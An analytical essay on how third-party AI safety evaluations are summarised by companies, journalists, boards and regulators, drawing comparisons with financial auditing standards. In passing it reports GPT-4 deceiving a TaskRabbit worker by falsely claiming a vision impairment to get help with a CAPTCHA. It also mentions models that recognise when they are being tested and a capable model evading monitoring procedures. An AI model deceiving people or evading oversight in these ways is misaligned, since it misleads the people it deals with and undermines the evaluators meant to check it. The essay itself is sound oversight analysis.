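A company can describe an outside test in its own system card. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* summarised a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC had found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help.

OpenAI included the most important limits when it reported this null result as "ineffective". It disclosed that ARC had not tested the final version or a version that ARC had fine-tuned for the task, and that ARC would need to test both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

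The card's best-known passage didn't mention that a researcher carried out the model's commands on web pages. In that passage, OpenAI described how GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC explained in its own fuller account that the researcher carried out the commands because ARC had no good tool for letting the model use web pages. Vice reported in its headline that GPT-4 had "hired" an unwitting worker. Because GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, the example is fair evidence that the model could deceive someone, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could have completed the whole task alone.

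Companies can also mislead with a precise but uninformative phrase. For example, Anthropic's August risk report used "not yet by a factor of 2" for an estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic was more candid about the November assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. In the updated AP story on KSL, he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. He added that the assessment was separate from the company's new programme of embedded evaluators, which a reader could easily confuse with it.

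### The HireVue audit

A company can quote an auditor accurately and still give too broad an impression, as an earlier dispute over HireVue shows. HireVue sells software for video job interviews, including algorithms that score candidates. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, partly over its analysis of candidates' faces.

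HireVue then hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one use of its product, ready-made assessments for early-career hiring. ORCAA considered what could go wrong for groups such as candidates and employers, and how HireVue dealt with those concerns.

In January 2021 HireVue announced the result in a press release that presented the company as a leader in transparent and ethical AI. The release quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In the same release, HireVue said it was dropping facial analysis from new assessments.

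Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read ORCAA's audit and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it did not support the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. ORCAA had looked at a narrow use, and had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had attacked. HireVue also set conditions on access to the report, which made it harder for outsiders to discuss it openly.

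HireVue had a reasonable defence. Its press release named the use that ORCAA had audited, so a careful reader could find the scope. The company had commissioned an outside audit and made the report available when many competitors did neither. It said it had ended facial analysis because its analysis of candidates' language had improved and the visual data added little.

The criticism still seems right about the overall impression, because announcing the audit and the end of facial analysis together made it easy to assume that ORCAA had assessed the facial analysis. ORCAA's quoted sentence made the problem worse by leaving out the audit's scope. "The ready-made assessments for early-career hiring work as advertised" would have been much harder to apply to the whole company.

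### What the press kept and cut

Several outlets covered METR's acceleration assessment within a day, including EconoTimes in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Radar Digital in *Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests, but company restricts study evidence* (2026). The table compares their coverage with the early version of the AP story and with coverage from two smaller publications.

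| Coverage | Numerical range | Lower estimate of 1.4, from all developers' models | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani, AP | None, though several caveats in words | No | Yes, but not how much of the best evidence they covered |
| EconoTimes | 1.3 to 3, 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.1 to 2.9 | No | Yes |
| Radar Digital | 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.1 to 2.9 | No | Yes, in the headline |
| Lorica, newsletter | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
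| Bot Mutiny | 1.3 to 3, 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes, in the headline |

All five mentioned the redactions, but only two included the 1.4 figure. EconoTimes and Radar Digital left it out but partly compensated by giving the range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other choices of analysis. A reader who saw only the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 might have thought METR had ruled out 1.4. Radar Digital also warned that the result did not mean Anthropic's overall productivity had nearly doubled, which readers could wrongly infer from the headline figure.

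Chan and Huamani kept more of the substance than the table shows. They reported that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR gives this last point as one of two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4, but the AP article doesn't include that number.

Lack of space can't fully explain what AP left out. KSL estimates that its copy of the AP story takes five to six minutes to read, while Lorica's item takes two and includes a range, the 1.4 figure and the redactions. However, Lorica was writing a day later for readers interested in technology. AP had to explain to a general audience what METR is and why it matters, and it gave much of the story to Anthropic's planned share sale and the call for a slowdown by the company's chief executive.

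AP also overstated a null result. It reported that the researchers found "there were no 'bottlenecks'" holding back Anthropic's progress. According to Lorica, METR had found no *obvious* bottlenecks for the next year, so AP left out both the time limit and the possibility that METR missed some.

Omissions can also make findings sound more worrying. AP reported METR's criticism that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, but did not mention that METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. A reader could reasonably have assumed that METR disputed Anthropic's whole risk assessment.

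Some facts about the process received little coverage. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. AP's early version and the articles in EconoTimes and Radar Digital did not mention either fact. Leaving out the dropped check is the more serious omission, because Anthropic's decision narrowed the assessment on a question that matters for safety.

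Several apparently separate reports were copies of the AP story under different headlines. The headline of Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) continues "Anthropic AI development growing", which is vague but hard to misread as a precise claim. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) adds "reportedly". A reader who saw the story in four places might have felt more confident in it, although all four copies came from the same two reporters. AP's decision to omit the range also affected readers of every outlet that reprinted the story.

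Specialist commentary can also lose qualifications. Mowshowitz reproduced METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but labelled it a "CI" (confidence interval). METR had offered that range as its judgement of what would not surprise it, while its calculated interval was 1.5 to 2.8. The label makes a judgement look like a statistical result, though readers still see the wider range.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reached a much stronger conclusion than AP did. The word "dramatically" echoes a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had written in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thought Anthropic already had. METR's main interval includes values both below and above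 two, so it does not settle whether the threshold has been met.

Cotra then estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas also takes computing. Let $A$ be the overall speed compared with the earlier period, and $s$ the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, the required speed-up in labour is

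$$U=\left(1+\frac{A-1}{s}\right)^2.$$

Cotra thinks algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. This corresponds to $s$ between one half and two thirds, and to a labour speed-up of about 6 to 9 times. Cotra used a rounder 4 to 9 and raised it to around 10, because new ideas get harder to find as progress continues. But if all the acceleration comes from AI, the same formula gives 2.1 to 2.6 for $A=1.3$ and 16 to 25 for $A=3$, so a fairly modest range in METR's estimate becomes more than a tenfold range in Cotra's.

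Cotra called the result very uncertain, mentioned the redactions, and disclosed not having worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Cotra also noted that the result fits informal reports by Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold speed-up. According to EconoTimes, METR gave the staff reports little weight because the staff had not thought about their answers for long. Repeating "ten times" without the range would make METR's finding sound far more precise than it was.

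### Exaggeration in science news

Research on health news gives some idea of where exaggeration usually enters. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated only if it went further than the journal article.

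| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If exaggerated releases each led to as many stories, on average, as other releases, these figures imply that an exaggerated release preceded about 70% of the stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims and about 83% of those that misapplied animal results. Journalists added some exaggeration, but it was more likely to start with the universities. The study found little evidence that exaggerated releases received more coverage.

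Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their standard, so they could not detect exaggeration in the article itself. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 press releases about medical trials, along with the abstracts of the trial articles. It found "spin", meaning an undue emphasis on the benefits of a treatment, in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the releases. A release was 5.6 times as likely to have spin if the abstract's conclusion did. An evaluator's executive summary serves much the same purpose as an abstract, so this is a reason for evaluators to take particular care over it.

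Both studies were observational, so a striking topic might have led everyone to exaggerate independently. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They gave some of the releases more cautious headlines and claims, an explicit caveat about causation, or both. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the trial had assigned a cautious release and 52% when it had not.

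The difference was much larger, 60% against 32%, when the researchers grouped the releases by the wording the press offices actually used. That comparison is not randomised, and offices may have accepted the cautious wording more readily for some studies than for others. The trial is therefore modest evidence that better releases cause better headlines. The researchers found no sign that cautious claims reduced coverage.

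These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. A university publicises its own research, whereas an AI company often publicises somebody else's test of its product, so the company has a stronger reason to report findings selectively and the evaluator has less control over the wording. But evaluators such as METR also publish their own reports, which journalists can read directly. Exaggeration about AI can also go in either direction, since a company may want a model to look safe and an editor may want it to look alarming.

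Journalists' tendency to follow the text in front of them probably carries over to coverage of AI evaluations. The coverage of the acceleration assessment is consistent with this, since METR put the redactions first and all five publications reported them. But the redactions were also newsworthy, so this one case can't show that the publications reported them because they came first. Still, an evaluator loses little by putting the main limit in the same sentence as the main result, where a company or journalist would have to cut it deliberately.

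## How boards and regulators use the reports

Boards and regulators can do more than newspaper readers when a qualification is missing. A company's directors could delay a release until someone supplies it, and a regulator could demand more information or impose a fine. Both can also ask for evidence that the public never sees. It is hard to tell how often they use these powers, because boards deliberate in private and most of the rules about outside evaluation are new.

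### What reaches the boards

OpenAI has described the clearest route from an evaluation to its directors. In September 2024 it announced that its leaders would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release. Below the board, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). An outside finding could therefore be summarized twice before a director hears of it. Transluce's findings are an exception, because the safety committee will receive them in full.

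Anthropic has committed to sharing summaries of evaluations with its board and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. The Trust can also request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR did review two sections of that report under agreements with the company. A review commissioned by the Trust might have covered different sections, and the Trust could have asked for the result directly.

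Google DeepMind has the least documented route from outside evaluation to the board. Under its February 2025 framework, internal safety councils could approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level. There is no public record of how an outside evaluation would get from those councils to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

None of the three companies has published a record of how its directors weighed a particular outside evaluation before a release, so it is unclear whether the directors read the reports closely or saw only a one-line summary.

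The companies' safety frameworks give outside evaluations little formal weight. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria and found that most outside involvement was at the company's discretion. OpenAI would work with third parties to test safeguards if it considered this necessary and if high-quality testing was available. Google DeepMind treated outside input on safeguards as optional and advisory. All 12 companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

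Some contracts have since gone further than the frameworks. Anthropic, for example, promised not to veto the reports of METR's embedded team, but the promise covers one evaluator and does not oblige the board to do anything with the reports. The companies describe outside evaluation as a supplement. Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains that internal teams typically assess a model's abilities and then its safeguards, and that third parties can "complement and support" both stages. OpenAI likewise calls third-party evaluations "additional evidence" for claims about its models.

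### METR's two reviews of automated research at Anthropic

METR reviewed the sections on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports and both times agreed with the company about the level of catastrophic risk. A director who read only that METR agreed would have missed a different problem each time.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer hard enough for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

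In its updated review, METR identified several weaknesses in the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Estimates of 49% and 0.1% would both have been recorded as "unlikely", but only the second would give much support to Anthropic's conclusion. The survey also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards low answers.

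Five of the 16 staff surveyed initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, and four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. A director who read Anthropic's statement would not have known that five participants had first given a more worrying answer.

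METR also doubted that the argument would hold even if the survey was right. Models could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research, by taking over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, but it had not argued that models would automate AI research before, for example, dangerous research in biology.

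METR picked out five main claims from the section and agreed with four, including the overall conclusion. It was uncertain about the fifth, that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low for now. Summarizing this as "METR agrees" therefore omits its uncertainty about the central step in the argument.

The agreement also came too late to support the release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and METR began its official review on 6 March and gave Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then METR could rely on its own tests and on more than two months of uneventful public use. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but directors deciding whether to release a new model can't have it. A company that relied on such evidence would be releasing the model before it knew whether the risk was low.

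METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It said the conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had.

The August report covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems.

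METR published its review on 5 November, as part of its wider assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. It judged that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the risk is high. But a director who saw only the first would not have known to ask whether Anthropic should already be taking whatever steps it had planned for after the warning.

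| | February report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| What METR agreed with | Catastrophic risk was very low | Catastrophic risk was low |
| What "METR agrees" leaves out | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it | The models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |
| What a director could have asked | What evidence will we have before the next release? | What should have changed in July, and has it? |

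The delay matters more for the August report. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, those 16 weeks brought about as much progress as 32 weeks at the earlier pace. Directors who waited for the review before preparing would have lost much of the warning time.

"METR reviewed the August report" would also be misleading, because METR's two reviews covered automated research and misalignment, and the second relied on Anthropic's document alone. Neither covered chemical or biological weapons. According to the blog post, Anthropic had revised an earlier risk rating in that area after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous content.

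### What four sets of rules require

A rule about outside evaluation can require a test, a disclosure that a test took place, or a statement of what the test covered. A statement of coverage is the most useful of these to someone interpreting the result, but current rules mostly leave it out.

The EU comes closest to requiring a test. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess and mitigate those risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or by another method. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its enforcement powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and having a model recalled.

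The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own evaluations. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that has already complied, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

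Both exemptions could be broad. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online summary, notes that "similarly safe" depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Two models with the same scores can misbehave at different rates, particularly if one of them recognises when it is being tested.

The breadth of the second exemption depends on who counts as qualified. The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the office wrote that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. This is a sensible aim, but companies often pay for their own evaluations. If the office's requirements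 were so strict that few evaluators qualified, more companies could truthfully report that they could not find one.

Companies that sign the Code send the AI Office a report on each model. They include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why no outsider took part. Officials can therefore read whatever an evaluator wrote about the scope of its work. The public may see only a summary of the company's report, and the Code does not require that summary to state the scope of the outside evaluation.

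California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

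A developer could comply with SB 53 by reporting that no outsider took part in its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If the framework promises little about outside testing, the developer is unlikely to be fined for doing little of it.

The company behind the fictional Heron 2 could probably meet the requirement by writing, "An independent organisation tested the model's resistance to requests for ransomware." That sentence is true and gives some idea of the extent of the organisation's involvement, but it leaves out the 300 attempts, the five days, the unskilled attacker and the fact that safeguards were on.

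New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely. Like California's law, the amended Act requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A federal law could still override both state laws. Duball reported in September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Congress had tried to override state AI rules but remained at an impasse.

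President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

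The accord is unusual in linking an outside report directly to a board. But auditing controls is different from testing a model, because an auditor could correctly find that a company follows all its monitoring procedures even if a capable model could evade them. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticised the arrangement in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, and asked who audits the auditors. Her concern is reasonable, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work.

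In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who started on 31 December and took eleven weeks, as METR did for its acceleration assessment, would finish in mid-March, more than six weeks after the target date for the committee meetings. The committees may therefore have only internal reports to consider when they first meet.

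| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Requires an outside test? | Requires disclosure of one? | Requires a public statement of its scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law that the Commission can now enforce | Yes, with two exemptions | Yes, to the AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | Yes, to the public | No, only the extent of outside involvement |
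| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, as in California | No, as in California |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | An audit of internal controls | To a board committee | No |

Requiring a test would not help much if the company could choose a very narrow one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A company that only has to report that it was tested has a reason to choose a cheap test that it expects to pass.

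New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The center also warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Documented responses to adverse findings

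In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined what happened after evaluators found something wrong. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, of which 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards.

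| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate response that the company documented publicly | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 of 211 | 0.5% |

The study counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. The 86% of findings without such a response could therefore include a flaw that a company fixed within a day without mentioning the evaluator. The figure does not show that companies ignored six out of seven serious warnings.

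Companies have several reasons to stay quiet about a fix. A detailed description could help attackers find similar flaws. The company may have already known about the problem, or the fix may have been one of many changes in the next model. Some findings were also recent. A company that received a report in August 2026 had less than four months to respond before the study appeared. But a response that a company does document may not work, and outsiders do not always check, as with OpenAI's update to the GPT-5.5 safeguards.

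Let $a$ be the true share of significant-risk findings that received an adequate response, and $q$ the chance that a company publicly documents such a response and credits the finding. If every documented response was adequate, the study would observe a share of $aq$, so

$$a=\frac{0.14}{q}.$$

If companies document every response, they responded to only 14% of the findings. If they document half, they responded to 28%, and if they document one in five, they responded to 70%. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they document, so the study is compatible with both widespread neglect and fairly diligent companies that rarely document their responses.

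The sample could understate or overstate how strongly companies respond to findings. If a company fixes a problem before release, the evaluator may never publish it as an adverse finding. Some of the fixes that Brundage and colleagues mention, made after government pre-release tests, may be missing from the public record for this reason. The study also could not count findings that companies suppressed, which may have received the weakest responses.

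The study does support its own narrower conclusion that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. This is a problem even if every company is diligent, because customers and regulators can't tell which ones are. Directors are in a better position because they can ask for a list of every adverse finding with the fix, the retest result, or the reason for doing nothing.

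The policy figures have similar limits. Officials may act on a report without citing it, and a finding about a single model may not call for a new rule. But binding action usually leaves a public record, so a count of one in 211 is stronger evidence that regulators have seldom used their powers in response to these findings. Most of those powers are new. SB 53 and the Commission's power to enforce the AI Act both took effect only in the last year of the period studied.

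### Too much trust in clean reports, too little in adverse ones

A board or regulator can err by treating a clean report as proof of safety or by dismissing an adverse one as a quirk of the test. How much each mistake matters depends on the quality of the test and the stakes.

The earlier formula for a null result can be extended to tests that sometimes raise false alarms. Let $p$ again be the chance, before the test, that a serious problem exists, $d$ the chance that the test finds it if it does, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if it does not. The chance of a problem after each kind of report is

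$$P_{\text{clean}}=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)},\qquad P_{\text{adverse}}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a problem before it is evaluated, and the evaluation has a 60% chance of detecting a problem that exists and a 10% chance of reporting one that doesn't. A clean report lowers the chance of a problem to 10%, and an adverse report raises it to 60%. If a pause would let the company find and fix the problem, directors who weigh only the cost of the pause against the loss from an unfixed problem should pause when the chance of a problem is greater than the cost divided by the loss.

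| Loss from an unfixed problem, compared with the cost of a pause | Pause if the chance is above | After a clean report (10%) | After an adverse report (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5% | Pause | Pause |
| 8 times | 12.5% | Release | Pause |
| 1.25 times | 80% | Release | Release |

The report changes the decision only in the middle row. When the possible loss is very large, as it is for catastrophic risks, a clean report from a mediocre test isn't enough to justify a release. With the figures in the first row, the test would have to find more than about 81% of serious problems for a clean result to justify one. Directors therefore need some estimate of $d$, which they can't get from a statement that the model passed.

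When the flaws are minor, overreacting is the bigger danger. A company that stopped a release for every adverse finding would waste much effort on false alarms and might delay a model with better safeguards than the one already in use. It would also have a strong reason to hire evaluators who rarely find anything.

A retest is often cheaper than a pause, but directors can give it too much weight as well. Suppose a second evaluator checks the adverse finding with a test that is just as reliable and whose errors are independent of the first test's. If the second result is also adverse, the chance of a problem rises from 60% to 90%. If it is clean, the chance falls only to 40%, which is still twice what it was before anyone tested the model. One clean result does not cancel one adverse result, because each test misses real problems four times as often as it raises false alarms. The exception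 is a finding that someone can check directly. For example, engineers can discard the adverse finding if they can show that the reported success came from a bug in the test.

The Belfer Center's figures make it plausible that companies give adverse findings too little weight, though they can't establish it. There is no similar count of clean reports that people trusted too much. One would be harder to compile because researchers can follow up on a published warning that was ignored, while a problem that a test missed may stay unknown until it causes harm.

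Regulators can influence both mistakes through what they reward. If adverse reports lead to fines and bad publicity, while clean reports on narrow tests have no consequences, companies will prefer narrow tests. A regulator could reduce this incentive by penalising unexplained gaps in scope and failures to respond, instead of adverse findings. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, drawing on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Under such a system, a company that received an adverse report, fixed the problem and passed a retest could be better off than a competitor that had never tested for the problem.

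## How auditors state limited scope, and what AI reporting standards require

Financial auditors face much the same problem as AI evaluators. They see part of a company's records for a limited time, and strangers then rely on what they write. To deal with this, the profession ties a report's wording to the work behind it, so an auditor who did less, or saw less, has to use weaker wording. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets the main international rules.

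### What an auditor may write

The board's standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance on things other than past financial statements, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. It sets out two levels of assurance, which is the confidence a report is meant to give its readers. For reasonable assurance, practitioners do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then give a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and accept more risk, and may write only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement was materially wrong. They must also summarise their work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

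The standard sets no percentages, but the earlier notation gives an idea of the difference. If $p$ is the chance that a serious error exists and $d$ the chance that the work would find it, the chance that an error exists and goes unnoticed is

$$p(1-d).$$

With $p$ at 50%, a practitioner needs $d$ to be at least 90% to keep this risk to 5%, or at least 60% to keep it to 20%. By the earlier formula for a null result, the chance of an error after a clean report is about 9% when $d$ is 90% and about 29% when $d$ is 60%.

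Under ISA 705, auditors must modify their opinion if the accounts are wrong or if the auditors could not get enough evidence. The wording depends on whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it extends beyond particular items or affects a large part of the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
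| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" the problem and explains it in the section directly after the opinion. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

Auditing standards also cover gaps that the client causes. The auditor must ask management to lift the restriction and, if it refuses, tell the board and look for evidence elsewhere. If the possible effects of the gap are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable, or else disclaim an opinion. AI evaluators have no equivalent duty. When Anthropic dropped METR's check of how the company divided its computing power, METR could disclose this, but no professional rule covered how METR should adjust its conclusion.

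Agreed-upon procedures, under ISRS 4400, are the most limited type of engagement. The client agrees to a list of procedures, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results without an opinion or conclusion. The client, not the practitioner, is responsible for whether the procedures suit the purpose. Practitioners should avoid words such as "certify" and "verify", which suggest an opinion, and vague verbs such as "test" and "examine" unless they specify what they did.

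The fictional Heron 2 evaluation would read very differently in each form.

| Form | What the evaluator could write |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the safeguards met the company's published standard on 13 March |
| Limited assurance | In the tests we describe, nothing came to our attention to suggest that the safeguards fell short of that standard |
| Qualified opinion | Except for trusted accounts, which we could not examine, the safeguards met the standard |
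| Disclaimer | We could not get enough evidence to give an opinion |
| Agreed-upon procedures | We made the 300 agreed attempts, and none produced a working program |

The testers' evidence supports only the last row. They had no published standard to measure against, and 300 rewordings in five days would hardly be enough for an opinion on the safeguards as a whole.

### Three AI reports in auditors' terms

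UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards comes closest to agreed-upon procedures. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and the main result, that one attack pattern worked on all of them, is a fact that someone with the same access could check. But UK AISI's experts devised the attack themselves. ISRS 4400 would have required the client to agree to it beforehand, which would ruin a test of whether experts can surprise the company.

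METR's review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's August report resembles a qualified opinion. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but made an exception for the early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed. An auditor would have to decide whether Anthropic's position on the threshold was wrong or merely lacked evidence. METR's "plausible" doesn't distinguish between the two. It is arguably more informative than either finding, but harder to act on.

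In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR gave three time horizons and trusted none of them, but still concluded from other evidence that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The report roughly combines a disclaimer on the measurement with limited assurance on the risk. ISA 705 bars auditors who disclaim an opinion on a set of accounts from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers could think the clean opinion covers all the accounts. METR did nothing improper, because it was answering two separate questions, but its readers could make the same mistake.

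AI evaluations differ from audits in several ways, one of which is that they lack agreed criteria. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners can accept a job only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and available to readers. Accountants have a large body of accounting rules, but an evaluator who has to judge whether a risk is "low" may have only the company's own definition, or none. ISAE 3000 allows suitable criteria that a company wrote itself, so a specific threshold in a safety framework might qualify. Drawing partly on established auditing practice, Apollo Research proposes that developers state testable safety claims, which would at least give evaluators something to measure against.

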